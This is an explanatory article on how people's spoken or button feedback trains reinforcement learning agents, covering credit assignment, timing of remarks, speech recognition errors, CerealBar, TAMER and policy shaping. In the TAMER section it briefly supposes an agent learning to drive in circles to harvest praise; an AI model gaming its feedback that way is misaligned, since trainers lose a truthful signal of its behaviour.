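# Feedback in Words from People to Reinforcement Learning Agents During Training

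## What is feedback in words during training, and why use it?

Reinforcement learning is a way of building programs that improve by trial and error. The program, called an agent, acts, receives a number that scores the result, and gradually shifts its behaviour towards whatever earns higher numbers. In most applications those numbers come from a formula that a programmer wrote in advance. Feedback in words adds a trainer, a person who watches the agent while it is still learning and speaks or types remarks about what it is doing. These remarks change what the agent learns. Researchers have worked on such agents since the 1990s, first on ones that play simple computer games, and later on robots and the language models behind chatbots.

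### One remark and its parts

A small wheeled robot has to drive to a cube on a table, pick it up and put it down at a target spot. It goes left, and the trainer says, "That's wrong! You should have gone right. Now try to go up!" *Interactive Reinforcement Learning from Natural Language Feedback* (Tarakli, Vinanzi and Di Nuovo, 2024) uses this remark to illustrate ECLAIR, a system in which a language model interprets what trainers say to a robot. The task is simple enough to help explain the basic terms of reinforcement learning.

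The table is a grid of 25 cells. The *state* is everything the learner takes into account. Here, that is the robot's cell and whether it has picked up the cube, which gives 50 possible states. In each state the robot can take one of six *actions*: go up, down, left or right, pick up the cube, or put it down. An *episode* is one attempt at the task. It starts from a marked cell and ends when the robot puts the cube down or after 15 steps, whichever comes first. The *policy* is the rule the robot uses to choose an action in each state, and training is supposed to improve it.

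The *reward* is the number that the robot receives after an action. A learner tries to maximise the total over time, not just the next reward, and later rewards usually count for less. The *action value*, or Q-value, of an action *a* in a state *s* is the total that the robot can expect:

Q(*s*, *a*) = E[R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + …]

R₀ is the reward for the action itself, R₁ the reward one step later, and so on. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much future rewards count. E is the average over everything that may happen if the robot takes action *a* and follows its policy from then on.

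Suppose that the robot loses one point for every step, that γ is 1, and that the robot could finish in four steps if it went right. Going right is then worth −4. Going left is worth −6, because the robot takes one step the wrong way and another to come back before it starts on the same four. The robot would go right if it knew these values, but until it learns them it has to try both directions. The immediate reward doesn't help it choose, because it loses one point whichever way it steps. The difference appears only in the total at the end of the episode, and the robot has to work out which choice caused it. This problem is called *credit assignment*, and it is a large part of why trial-and-error learning is slow.

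The trainer's remark addresses this problem in three ways. "That's wrong" is *evaluative feedback*, a judgement on something the robot has already done. "You should have gone right" is *corrective feedback*, which names the action the robot should have taken instead. "Now try to go up" is *guidance*, which concerns the next action. Papers don't always follow these definitions. Some count evaluative feedback as a kind of advice, and a few also use "advice" for demonstrations.

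### When the learner updates

Researchers often call this kind of training "real-time", which can refer to when the person speaks or when the agent changes. When the agent changes matters more in practice, because it determines whether trainers can see the effect of a remark and adjust the next one. The fastest updates happen within the episode, so the agent's action values have already changed when it takes its next step. A conversational agent can update after each turn, once the user has replied. Updates are much slower when developers release an agent, collect what its users say to it, and retrain it for the next release, so a user who complains may never use the version trained on that complaint.

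Feedback in words differs from several similar uses of language, the most familiar of which is the task instruction that a person writes beforehand. Rashidi Laleh and Nili Ahmadabadi (2024), in *A Survey on Enhancing Reinforcement Learning in Complex Environments*, distinguish such instructions from what they call a dynamic, real-time communication loop, in which the person can give corrective or evaluative comments at any time step. In one of their examples of written instructions, an agent playing the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* earned extra reward for completing each instruction. Those instructions stay the same however badly the agent plays, whereas a trainer's comments depend on what the agent has just done.

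Feedback in words also differs from preference ratings. In the usual form of reinforcement learning from human feedback, the method that developers adapted for chatbots, raters compare stored outputs and pick the better one. Developers then train a reward model to predict these judgements and use it to train the agent. The raters don't watch the agent learn, and they only choose between options they are given.

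The hardest distinction to draw is between a correction that an agent learns from and one that it only obeys. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey, sorts the field by when an agent receives language and what that language modifies. Feedback at inference time, when the agent is in use, refines its reasoning on the current task, while feedback used as a learning signal changes the agent's parameters, the stored numbers that determine its behaviour. A practical test is to put the robot back in the same cell without the trainer. If it goes left again, it obeyed the earlier correction but did not learn from it.

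A single remark can fall on both sides of this line. ECLAIR uses "wrong" and "right" to change the robot's action values, but it carries out "up" by making that the next action, so the robot learns from going up only through what happens afterwards. *Yes, this Way! Learning to Ground Referring Expressions into Actions* (2023) describes another mixed case, in which the agent receives comments during an episode as part of its input, with no direct tie to the reward, and has to work out what the words mean. This agent does learn during training, but part of what it learns is how to use a speaker's help, which has little value once the speaker is gone.

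### Why words

Tarakli and colleagues stress two weaknesses of reinforcement learning. Writing a reward formula that covers every side of a task without encouraging unwanted behaviour is hard and takes technical skill. An agent that explores a large set of behaviours also learns slowly and, if it is a robot, may do damage in the process. A person who knows the task but could not program it can help with both problems.

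This argument also applies to feedback given by pressing a button, but a button press conveys less than words can. If a robot has six possible actions, a button press meaning "wrong" rules out one and leaves five, while "You should have gone right" leaves only one. The difference grows with the number of actions. An agent that writes sentences has practically endless possible actions, so "wrong" rules out almost none of them.

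*Teaching Machines to Describe Images via Natural Language Feedback* (2017) argues that a sentence is a much stronger learning signal than a numerical reward, because a person can use it to point out where a mistake occurred and suggest how to fix it. Pointing out the mistake helps with credit assignment, and suggesting a fix helps with exploration. The paper's example is a household robot that keeps serving food on an ashtray because it mistakes the ashtray for a plate. Its owner should be able to correct this without going into the software.

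Words can also give a reason. *Social Learning through Interactions with Other Agents* (2024), a survey, gives the example of a student who adds 18 and 17 and gets 25. A teacher can mark the answer wrong, give the correct answer of 35, or say "you forgot to carry over the tens term". Only the last should also help with the next sum, provided the learner can use it.

That proviso is the main argument against using words. A learning algorithm can use a button press directly, but someone has to build the machinery that connects "right" or "carry over" to particular actions and states. Tarakli and colleagues note that earlier systems often needed heavily annotated data or several demonstrations of the task to make the connection. The early systems below all require this extra work, and they differ mostly in where it is done.

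There is also evidence that people who have only a button try to say more with it than it can express. In *Experiments in socially guided machine learning*, Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal had people train a simulated robot on a new task, in a setting named Sophie's World, by rewarding and punishing it as it learned by reinforcement. The learning algorithm, like most of its kind, treated each reward as feedback on what the robot had just done. The trainers used rewards that way, but they also used them to guide the robot towards what they wanted it to do next. They also changed how they trained it as they formed an idea of how it learned.

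Suppose the robot in the earlier example makes a clumsy detour before arriving beside the cube. The trainer presses "reward", meaning "yes, pick that up". This is sensible advice, but the algorithm credits the detour, so the robot wrongly learns that the detour was good.

Thomaz and Breazeal responded in 2006 by modifying the simulated robot so that it could also take guidance. In later work they gave trainers a separate button for encouragement, and people then used the evaluation channel less to encourage the robot. Tarakli and colleagues applied the finding when they needed a comparison system that received only evaluative feedback. They gave participants two buttons, marked "correct" and "wrong", to prevent them from giving guidance. The evidence is limited because Sophie's trainers did not speak to the robot and the analysis of their behaviour was descriptive. It gives a reason to offer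 people a richer channel, but does not show whether an agent learns better from one.

### Three early systems

The idea of a program that takes advice goes back to John McCarthy's 1958 proposal for an "advice taker". Maclin and Shavlik (1996), in *Creating Advice-Taking Reinforcement Learners*, applied it to an agent learning from rewards. An observer watched the agent and could make a suggestion at any time. The observer wrote suggestions in a small programming language rather than English, using words such as IF, WHEN and REPEAT. Nandivada (2000), in *Artificial Neural Networks (1 of 4)*, a lecture on the 1994 version of the system, reproduces a sample from a video game: if an enemy is near to the west and an obstacle is near to the north, move east and then north.

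The agent used a neural network that took in what the agent sensed and output a value for each action. Maclin and Shavlik's program translated the advice into additional hidden units, the nodes between the network's inputs and outputs. For the sample above, one new unit responded to the combination of enemy and obstacle and favoured moving east. The second move depended on the first, so the network also received a record of the previous step as an input, and another new unit favoured moving north if the agent had just moved east under this plan. Ordinary reinforcement learning then adjusted the new connections along with the old ones, so it could refine good advice and gradually remove the effect of bad advice.

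In Nandivada's first experiment, the agents trained for 1,000 episodes, received one of four sets of advice, and trained for 2,000 more episodes. Agents that trained for 3,000 episodes without advice reached an average total reward of 1.32. The advised agents reached between 1.72 and 2.01, a gain of roughly 30 to 50 percent. Their behaviour also changed in line with the advice they received. With advice on eliminating enemies, the mean number of captures rose from 0.15 to 0.44, and with advice on what to do when surrounded, survival rose from 32.7 actions to 46.2. The final reward differed little whether the agents received the advice at the start, after 1,000 episodes or after 2,000.

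These results show that a network could absorb advice in the middle of training. But the experimenters had fixed the points at which the advice went in, so the results don't show whether a person watching the agent would pick good moments and give good advice. Advice from such a person was part of the plan for a US National Science Foundation grant for research of this kind. Its abstract, reproduced on Grantome, describes the goal of widening the narrow "information pipeline" between humans and machine learners. Advisers would not need to know anything about the learner's internals, and their advice would not have to be completely correct.

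In *Cobot*, Isbell, Shelton and colleagues describe a software agent of the same name in LambdaMOO, a text-only online community where users moved between described rooms, talked, and typed verbs to perform actions. Every few minutes Cobot chose one of nine actions, such as introducing two users to each other, bringing up a topic, commenting on the mood of the room, starting a round of a popular word game called "roll call", or staying silent. Any user could type "reward" or "punish" at any time. Cobot also accepted verbs the community already used to show approval or disapproval, such as "hug" and "spank", but gave them less weight.

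Users gave feedback in ordinary words, but each word counted only as a positive or negative number. Cobot assigned that number to its most recent self-initiated action and passed some of the credit back to earlier ones. Cobot also had an older set of fixed responses to what users did. Some users rewarded or punished it for those responses, and the learner wrongly applied their feedback to self-initiated actions.

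Users liked different things, so Isbell and colleagues had Cobot learn a separate policy for each user and act on a mixture of the policies of those in the room. This also kept a few active users from dominating its behavior. Between May and October 2000, Cobot took 63,123 actions and received 3,171 rewards and punishments from 254 users, about one for every twenty actions. Most of these users (218) gave feedback 20 times or fewer, while one, "User M", gave it 594 times, nearly a fifth of the total.

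For most users, Cobot learned almost nothing, and its policies stayed close to choosing each of the nine actions with equal probability, about 0.11. For User M, it learned to choose roll calls with probability 0.99, which matched M's rewards, and its behaviour changed noticeably whenever M came in. Some preferences were subtler. User O, for example, disliked roll calls mainly when there had just been several.

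The average reward, the usual measure of success in reinforcement learning, fell over the five months. Isbell and colleagues attribute this to users growing bored with actions they had enjoyed at first, and to users no longer bothering to reward Cobot once it had learned their preferences. M, for example, gave less feedback over time even though Cobot's policy for M matched M's tastes almost perfectly. A person's silence can therefore mean satisfaction, which is a problem for an algorithm that treats the absence of reward as a zero.

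Kuhlmann, Stone and colleagues (2004), in *Guiding a Reinforcement Learner with Natural Language Advice*, aimed to let people advise agents in full English sentences. Their agents played keepaway, a part of the RoboCup competition's simulated football in which three "keepers" try to keep the ball from two "takers" in a 20-by-20-metre square. The keepers earned a constant reward for each time step they kept the ball. A keeper with the ball could hold it or pass to a teammate. In slides on the project, Kuhlmann describes how a person would watch the agents learn and then advise them in natural language, naming a condition and an action for that condition.

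A separate advice unit sat beside the learned action values, and the program added the two together:

Q(*s*, *a*) = Q_learned(*s*, *a*) + Q_advice(*s*, *a*)

The advice term was normally zero. When a rule's condition held, the term became +2.0 for an action the rule recommended and −2.0 for one it warned against. For example, a rule to hold the ball if no opponent was within 8 metres raised the estimated value of holding by 2.0 in those situations. If holding turned out badly there, the learned term could fall until it cancelled the bonus, and the keeper had in effect unlearned the advice. The rule itself stayed the same, whereas Maclin and Shavlik's network altered the advice.

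Kuhlmann and colleagues tried four rules, which they call "first thoughts" from watching the players train. They ran five trials with each rule and five without any. The rule about holding the ball helped consistently, as did one that favoured passing to a teammate in a different quarter of the field with no opponents in it. A rule about open passing lanes helped less, and one against passing along the edges gave no reliable benefit. To the researchers' surprise, the holding rule improved the keepers' play without making them learn faster. Two or more rules together usually did worse than one alone, possibly because rules that recommended different actions cancelled each other out. The keepers had an unrealistic 360-degree view so that the program could always tell whether a rule applied.

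In these trials, the agents received the advice once, at the start, and it stayed active to the end, so nobody commented on the agents as they learned. The advice was written in CLang, a formal language for RoboCup coaches, and Kuhlmann and colleagues tested the translator from English separately. They wrote English versions of 500 CLang statements, trained the translator on 90 percent of them and tested it on the rest. It got about a third of the new sentences completely right and most of the others mostly right, but a mostly right translation could still get a player's number or a "not" wrong.

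None of the three systems let an agent learn from the content of an ordinary sentence that a person gave it during training. The 2017 paper on describing images identified translation as the obstacle. It argued that turning advice into a short program can work for a maze or a football game, but hardly for tasks with many possible actions and varied language. Pretrained language models now do much of this translation, as in ECLAIR, and when the agent is itself a language model, developers can train it on its users' replies.

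## How does a remark reach the learner at the right moment?

An agent usually keeps moving while its trainer talks, so the system has to match each remark to the right move as well as translate it into something a learning algorithm can use. Suppose the table robot from the earlier example is driving about when the trainer says, "You should have gone right." A microphone has to pick up the sentence and a speech recogniser has to turn it into text. The system then has to use the time of the remark to work out which move it refers to, interpret the words, and pass the result to the learner. This chain is the *channel*, and a mistake or delay anywhere along it can make the robot learn the wrong thing from good advice.

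### Capture and transcription

Some remarks are lost or mistimed because of ordinary recording problems. For *Prosody as a Teaching Signal for Agent Learning* (2024), Knierim, Mitra and colleagues recorded people over the internet as they guided an agent through a small grid game, where they could say only "yes" or "no". The logging software sometimes skipped time stamps, and ten of the 14 sessions needed repair. The researchers could usually fill a gap using the records before and after it, but an agent learning during the session wouldn't have the later records yet. The microphones also picked up other sounds, mostly non-verbal, and the researchers used the transcripts to filter them out.

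Speech recognisers are usually measured by word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and extra words divided by the number of words spoken. Google gives a rate of 6.9 percent for its speech-to-text service, which Wang, Zhang and Yang (2022) used in *Incorporating Voice Instructions in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Self-Driving Cars*. If errors fell independently, about a third of six-word remarks would contain at least one. Many of these errors would do no harm, but a recogniser that outputs "left" for "right", or drops a "not", reverses the advice. Noise causes more errors, and not every test includes it. *Reducing Latency in LLM-Based Natural Language Commands Processing for Robot Navigation* (2025) tested its recogniser on 20 commands recorded in a silent environment.

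Recognisers can also trade accuracy for speed. Live transcription systems often show provisional text, revise it as more speech comes in, and then confirm it. *WhisperKit* (2025) compares several such systems and reports that one commercial service, Fireworks, was among the fastest but revised its provisional text so often that the paper calls it undesirable for real-time use. OpenAI's service offered no provisional text, but its confirmed text was the least accurate of those compared. Someone reading captions can tolerate a few revisions, but they are a bigger problem for a learner that cannot undo its updates. It may already have raised the value of going right when "go right" becomes "don't go right".

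A slower system can check the transcript before anything uses it. *Ontology Memory-Augmented ASR Correction for Long Text-Speech Interleaved Conversations* (2026) describes a method that corrects errors using the earlier conversation. It raises the average computing time from 0.53 seconds to about 3 seconds, yet users wait less than a second on average, because much of the work happens while they speak the next stretch. This suits people who talk continuously, but a trainer who makes one short remark and then watches would wait the full 3 seconds. The system in *Ask, Don't Guess* (2026) instead flags words that the recogniser probably got wrong and asks the speaker to repeat them. The recogniser can get the repeated words wrong too, and a moving agent takes more actions during the exchange.

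Even a perfect transcript leaves out tone of voice. In the squirrel game, 13 of the 14 trainers said "yes" and "no" with significantly different loudness, and "no" was generally louder. Knierim and colleagues then added loudness, energy and pitch to a learning algorithm and ran it on recordings from the four complete sessions. For three of the four trainers, the algorithm learned significantly more of the best actions than a version that used the words alone, though the difference across all four was not significant. The researchers had told the trainers that the agent would listen to how they spoke, and asked them to speak as they would to a two-year-old. People without such instructions may put less information into their voices.

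### Matching a remark to an action

Once the system has a signal and a time, it has to decide which action the signal is about. Suhr and Artzi (2022), in *Continual Learning for Instruction Following from Realtime Feedback*, use a simple rule for people who press a button while watching an agent. They subtract a response delay *d* of 0.2 seconds from the time of the press, and credit the action that was under way at that moment. The reward for action *i* is

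*r*ᵢ = sgn Σ { *f*ⱼ : *w*ᵢ < *t*ⱼ − *d* ≤ *w*ᵢ₊₁ }

Here *f*ⱼ is +1 for a positive press and −1 for a negative one, *t*ⱼ is the time of the press, and *w*ᵢ is when the trainer sees action *i* begin. The function sgn keeps only the sign of the sum, so three negative presses count the same as one. An action with no presses, or with presses that cancel out, gets no reward and contributes nothing to training.

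Suppose that an agent starts one action at 0 seconds and another at 0.7 seconds, and that the trainer presses "bad" at 0.8 seconds. Subtracting the 0.2-second delay gives 0.6 seconds, when the first action was still under way, so the feedback applies to the first action. Without the correction, it would apply to the second action, which had been running for only 0.1 seconds, too short a time for anyone to have judged it.

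A spoken remark is harder to match to an action than a button press because it lasts longer than the action it describes. If the agent still takes a new action every 0.7 seconds, and the person starts a two-second remark at 0.8 seconds instead of pressing a button, the remark ends at 2.8 seconds. Interpreting it with a language model adds a further delay. *Reducing Latency in LLM-Based Natural Language Commands Processing for Robot Navigation* compared two such systems and measured average delays of about 1.2 and 1.3 seconds. With the longer delay, the interpreted remark arrives at about 4.1 seconds. The same rule therefore gives three different answers, depending on whether the system recorded when the remark started, when it ended, or when its interpretation arrived.

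| Time recorded | After subtracting 0.2 s | Action that gets the blame |
|---|---|---|
| Start of the sentence, 0.8 s | 0.6 s | First |
| End of the sentence, 2.8 s | 2.6 s | Fourth |
| Arrival of the interpretation, 4.1 s | 3.9 s | Sixth |

The start of the sentence looks like the best choice, but the example assumes that the trainer began to speak as quickly as they would have pressed a button. Putting a sentence together probably takes longer, and the time varies from sentence to sentence. A fixed 0.2 seconds would then be too short. But a trainer can also say "at the corner" or "two moves ago", which a button can't express, so a system that understands the words may not need such an exact time.

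Even a single word can last about as long as a whole action in the example. In a second study, Knierim and colleagues recorded one person saying "yes" and "no" while playing three Atari games, and the words lasted between 0.61 and 0.76 seconds on average. The person sometimes reacted to what had just happened and sometimes anticipated what was about to happen, so the researchers matched each word to the play from half a second before it to half a second after it. Matching words only to earlier play would attach the anticipatory ones to the wrong events.

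A system can spread the credit over several actions instead of choosing one. TAMER, a method for learning from a trainer's approval, weights each recent action by how likely the delay between it and the feedback is. *Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (2020) traces this idea to research on how long people take to respond in visual search tasks. *Towards Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Feedback* (2021) notes that the best weights are still unclear, and that researchers often use equal weights up to the average human reaction time.

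In *DQN-TAMER*, Arakawa, Kobayashi and colleagues (2018) tested how much the timing of feedback matters, using a simulated trainer that approved whenever an agent in a maze moved closer to the goal. When the feedback came immediately, adding it to the ordinary reward made the agent learn faster. They then delayed some of the feedback, so that 30 percent of the signals came in the same step as the action, 60 percent one step later and 10 percent two steps later. With these delays, an agent that ignored them did about as well as one that received no feedback.

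Their own method applied each signal to several recent steps and assumed that delays of zero, one and two steps were equally likely. The assumption was wrong, but the agent still learned well. A harmless step just before or after a bad one can be blamed by mistake, but it also receives praise at other times, so many of these mistakes average out over many signals. This is encouraging for anyone who can't measure a trainer's delay exactly. However, the simulated delays never exceeded two steps, while a two-second sentence in the example above lasts almost three steps, and interpreting it takes more time. People also make fewer remarks than button presses, so there are fewer signals to average over.

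### Button presses in CerealBar

Suhr and Artzi tested their rule with human users over thousands of games of CerealBar, in which two players move around a shared 3D world and collect sets of three cards that differ in colour, shape and number. The leader, always a person, planned what the pair should do and typed instructions, and the agent carried them out as the follower. The agent could see only part of the world. It could move forward or back, turn left or right, or stop to mark an instruction as finished. At any time the leader could press a button or key to signal good or bad, or "reboot" the follower to end an attempt that was going badly.

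The users gave all of this feedback by pressing buttons and used words only to instruct the agent. Rashidi Laleh and Nili Ahmadabadi's survey nonetheless lists the study among systems with a real-time natural language loop. The study is still one of the best tests of the timing problem. Suhr and Artzi name feedback in natural language as a promising next step, and they expect it to carry much more information but also to make learning considerably harder.

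With the timing rule alone, about 63.1 percent of the agent's actions received a reward. People don't comment on every step, and a user who sees the follower turn may wait to find out where it is going. When an action had no reward, Suhr and Artzi therefore gave it the reward of the next action that had one, if that came within eight actions. They did not pass back a negative reward for stopping, since stopping at the wrong point doesn't make the earlier steps wrong. They also used the rules of the game to remove some unreliable examples, such as praise for an action that produced an invalid set of cards. The share of actions with a reward rose to 82.2 percent. In a sample of 100 instructions they checked by hand, about 7 percent of the rewards were wrong, no more than before.

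The agent learned from immediate rewards only, which amounts to setting the discount factor γ to zero. Suhr and Artzi chose this because it is simple and needs relatively few interactions. It also means that the agent relies on the user to judge where an action is leading. Each example changes the policy in the direction

*c* · *r* · ∇ log π(*a* | *x*, *o*)

where π(*a* | *x*, *o*) is the probability that the policy chooses action *a* given the instruction *x* and what the agent observes, *o*. A positive reward *r* makes the action more likely in that situation, and a negative one makes it less likely. The factor *c* adjusts for the fact that the feedback may be about an older version of the agent. It equals the action's probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the policy that played the game, up to a maximum of 1. If the agent used to make a certain mistake with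 probability 0.5 and now makes it with probability 0.05, *c* is 0.1, and the old complaint has a tenth of its original weight. Without this factor, complaints about mistakes that the agent had almost stopped making could have caused enormous updates.

Suhr and Artzi trained their first agent on 8,790 instructions from games between two people. In each of the 11 rounds that followed, users played with the current agent, and Suhr and Artzi then trained its successor from scratch on all the data so far. The experiment covered 3,368 games and 46,573 instructions and cost about $16,000. To measure accuracy, crowdworkers judged whether the agent had carried out each instruction in a sample, and every reboot counted as a failure. Accuracy rose from 66.7 to 82.1 percent and the average game score from 3.3 to 5.3, with most of the improvement in the first six rounds.

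Part of this gain might have come from the users, who were learning too. By the final round, for example, they gave more instructions that involved a single card and fewer that involved several. Suhr and Artzi therefore ran the first and last agents side by side and assigned them to users at random, without telling the users which one they had. The first agent, unchanged, now scored 70.4 percent accuracy, 3.7 points higher than at the start. The last agent reached 83.6 percent. Suhr and Artzi conclude that user adaptation explains roughly 20 percent of the improvement and that the rest comes from the agent's learning. Any study that compares an agent only with its own earlier results, while the same people keep training it, will mix the two effects.

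A second experiment compared versions of the system over five rounds. Passing rewards back to earlier actions helped less than Suhr and Artzi had expected. In the third round, the agent that did this was 80.3 percent accurate, against 78.1 percent for the one that didn't, but the simpler version soon caught up. Negative feedback mattered more, as an agent trained without it fell behind from about the third round and reached 76.8 percent in the fourth, compared with 81.0 percent for the full system. Another agent started with about a quarter of the human demonstrations and improved from 34.8 to 64.2 percent, although users rated only 2 percent of its first-round games positively.

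The weakness of the design is the delay before feedback affects the agent. The system matched a button press to an action to within a fraction of a second, but the user saw no effect for the rest of the game because training one model took about 29 hours and each agent combined the votes of ten models.

### Interpreting the words

Unlike a button press, a spoken remark has to be interpreted before the agent can learn from it. Wang, Zhang and Yang used BERT, a pretrained language model, to sort each transcript into a category that the car's learning algorithm could use. Their classifier was 94.4 percent accurate, so it misclassified about one remark in 18. Arakawa and colleagues report that a small robot car learned its way through a maze even though the program that classified its trainer's facial expressions reversed good and bad about 15 percent of the time. But that demonstration used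 a simple signal, where a mistake changes a plus to a minus, while a misinterpreted sentence can send the agent somewhere nobody suggested.

Newer systems use a general language model, which can handle phrases nobody listed in advance. *Bidirectional Human-Robot Communication for Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes BRIDGE, which lets people adjust a care robot's movements by speaking to it. The language model receives the last exchange and a summary of the planned movement, so it can work out which elbow the person means or what "a little bit more" refers to. If the meaning is still unclear, the robot asks a clarifying question, which it did after 17 percent of utterances in a study with 18 people aged 74 to 90.

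A system can also understand a remark correctly and still be wrong to act on it, because trainers make mistakes. *Knowing When to Yield* (2026) proposes that an agent treat a correction as a hypothesis until its own observations confirm or contradict it. If the trainer says that the cup is in the cupboard, the agent can look there before learning from the claim. This works for claims about the world and about how to do things, but not for preferences such as "I'd like it slower", which the agent can't check by observation.

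### Pausing, carrying on and learning in the background

Interpreting a remark takes time, and designers have to decide what the agent does meanwhile. In BRIDGE, the speech service sends the complete utterance once the person has finished speaking, and the robot stops while it queries the language model. On average, the changed movement came 1.7 seconds after the end of the utterance, with the language model taking 1.3 seconds and the program that replans the movement taking 0.4. Wang and colleagues kept the delay down by having the model write only the settings that change, since every extra word of output takes time.

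The pause stops the problem from getting worse while the robot interprets the remark, but it doesn't remove the problem, because the robot is still moving while the person talks. BRIDGE also has an easier task than a learner. It trains no policy and only changes the speed, force or position of a movement the robot has already planned, so it never has to work out which past action the complaint was about. Nothing in the study suggests that the robot would scratch in the right place the next day without being told again.

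A car in traffic can't stop for 1.7 seconds whenever someone speaks, so in Wang, Zhang and Yang's system the car keeps driving and takes ten steps a second. A two-second sentence therefore covers 20 steps, and an interpretation delay like BRIDGE's would add 13 more. An instruction that names an action overrides the car's own policy for a set period. The system credits praise or criticism of the driving to the state that preceded the remark by a preset delay. Suhr and Artzi use the same correction, and it has the same weakness with speech, because one preset delay can't fit both "good" and a full sentence.

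In *Towards Human-Centric Autonomous Driving*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) also keep the car moving, by dividing the work between two programs. A slow language model interprets the passenger's instructions, and a fast reinforcement learning agent makes the moment-to-moment decisions. The car does not have to wait for the language model, but an instruction has no effect on the driving until the model has finished interpreting it.

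Learning can also run in the background while the agent keeps using its old policy. OpenClaw-RL, which trains language-model agents on their users' replies, uses separate servers that run asynchronously, so conversations don't have to stop for training. Suhr and Artzi's rounds work similarly but update the agent more slowly. The drawback is that feedback always concerns a slightly outdated agent, which is the problem their factor *c* addresses. Trainers may also repeat a correction that the system has already received, because the agent's behavior hasn't changed yet.

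### What the trainer needs to see

Trainers can time and choose their remarks well only if they can tell what the agent is doing and whether it has understood them. Rashidi Laleh and Nili Ahmadabadi point out that most systems that use natural-language feedback lack two-way communication. The person gives advice, often only at certain time steps, and gets no explicit response.

The BRIDGE study shows that people can misjudge whether a robot has acted on what they said. Each participant tried three versions of the robot. The full system changed its movement and replied in words, the second version changed its movement silently, and the third paused when spoken to but then carried on as before. In the scratching task, where stickers marked the target, people noticed that the third version had ignored them and gave it very low marks for success. In the bathing task, where they asked the robot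 to wipe their arm harder or more softly, most rated the third version as successful, and its scores did not differ significantly from those of the full system. Some reported feeling changes in force that had not happened.

This kind of mistake would harm the training of an agent that learns. A trainer who believes that a correction has worked has no reason to repeat it, and a learner that takes silence for approval would then treat the uncorrected behaviour as correct. When the robot replied aloud, participants felt more confident that it had understood them and found it easier to tell what had changed. All of them preferred the version that talked. But the replies did not significantly improve their ratings of task success or control, and one participant thought that constant confirmations could become annoying. The clarifying questions were more popular.

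A robot also communicates through the way it moves. A *legible* movement exaggerates its direction early so that an observer can guess the goal sooner. A *predictable* one takes the short, efficient path that someone who already knew the goal would expect. *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether legible movement leads to better corrections. Sixty people each watched a robot arm try to place coloured shapes in matching holes 64 times, and could push the arm whenever they thought it was going wrong. Some had a weak robot, which would have succeeded in 25 percent of its attempts without help, and others had a competent one, which would have succeeded in 75 percent. The arm's movements were legible, predictable or deliberately misleading.

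The researchers found no evidence that legibility by itself made corrections earlier or more accurate, though with only ten people in each combination of conditions, they may have missed a small effect. Competence made a clear difference. People corrected a competent robot sooner than a weak one, as long as its movements were not misleading. When the movements were legible, people stepped in with 16 percent of the planned path left for the competent robot, compared with 4 percent for the weak one. The researchers had predicted that people would trust a competent robot and leave it alone.

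| | Weak robot | Competent robot |
|---|---|---|
| Failures that people did not correct | 11.3% | 2.8% |
| Successes that people corrected anyway | 2.0% | 9.8% |

The researchers suggest that people expect a lot of a competent robot and react at the first sign of trouble, but give a weak one the benefit of the doubt until it is clearly about to fail. If this carries over to spoken feedback, trainers would let the most mistakes pass at the start of training, when the agent is weakest and has the most to learn. Participants did miss more corrections in the first half of the session than in the second. But they corrected the arm by pushing it, and it only appeared to learn from the pushes, so the study can't show how people would respond to a robot that visibly improved when they spoke.

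Visible responses may matter for speech too. Knierim and colleagues ran pilots in which the agent followed a fixed path whatever the trainer said. The trainers adapted to it, and their voices became less expressive. In the main study, they had a hidden person steer the agent in response to the trainer's voice, partly so that trainers would keep reacting as they would to an agent that was listening.

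## How does one remark change what the agent does next?

Suppose the system has correctly identified that the trainer said "That's wrong" and was referring to the robot's move to the left. The learner still needs a rule for changing its behaviour in response. The rule can count "wrong" as a negative reward and let ordinary reinforcement learning adjust the behaviour from there. It can also lower the action value of going left, or make going left less probable in the policy without changing any values. A remark like "Now go up" can determine the next move without changing anything the robot has learned, while "never go near the edge" can remove some moves from the set the robot may choose from.

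The same remark can teach a robot different behavior depending on how the learning algorithm uses it. Suppose a person says "wrong" when a robot goes left. If the algorithm treats the remark as a reward of −1, the robot may still learn to go left, because a large reward later on can outweigh the penalty. No later reward can offset the remark if the algorithm treats it as a label meaning that left is not the best move. Researchers worked out most of these options with button presses, which are easy to turn into numbers, though deciding what the numbers mean is difficult.

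### Feedback as something to predict

In TAMER, described in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (Knox and Stone, 2009), the number is the trainer's opinion of a particular action in a particular state. The agent learns a model, Ĥ(*s*, *a*), that predicts the feedback the trainer would give for action *a* in state *s*. At every step, the program checks for new feedback and, if there is any, moves the model's prediction for the recent action part of the way towards it. The agent then takes the action with the highest prediction in its current state. If the trainer gave no feedback, the model doesn't change, because the trainer may have stopped watching or, like Cobot's users, may be satisfied.

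A TAMER agent does not add up future feedback, because the trainer has already looked ahead. Someone who presses "wrong" when the robot turns left has considered where turning left leads, so the agent can use the judgement as it stands. A summary by the University of Texas at Austin describes this as a discount factor of 0, which Suhr and Artzi also chose for CerealBar. An agent that did add up future praise might learn to drive in circles to collect more of it.

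The method usually needs no special mechanism for trying new actions. Each "wrong" lowers the prediction for the action just taken, until another action has the highest prediction and the agent tries that one. This can be slow when the trainer has to rule out many actions one by one.

Even so, the approach can be much faster than learning without a trainer. In *TAMER* (Knox and Stone, 2008), people trained an agent to play Tetris. By its third game the agent cleared more than 50 lines on average, and it learned about ten times faster than the best agents that had no trainer. People can also train an agent to do a task better than they can. The survey *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (Zhang, Torabi and colleagues, 2019) describes a test of Deep TAMER, a later version that uses a deep neural network, in which the agent outperformed its trainers at the task.

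### Feedback as evidence about the best action

Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues, in *Policy Shaping*, object to turning "right" and "wrong" into amounts of anything. They treat each press as a label, and the label as evidence, possibly mistaken, about which action is best. Their algorithm, Advise, needs an estimate of *C*, the probability that a label is correct. It counts the "right" labels for an action in a given state, subtracts the "wrong" ones, and calls the difference Δ. The probability that the action is a best one is then

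P = *C*^Δ / (*C*^Δ + (1 − *C*)^Δ)

Suppose *C* is 0.8. An action with no labels, or with as many "right" labels as "wrong" ones, has a probability of 0.5. One "right" raises this to 0.8, two to 0.94 and three to 0.98, while one "wrong" lowers it to 0.2. If *C* were 0.5, the labels would be no better than coin tosses and the probability would stay at 0.5.

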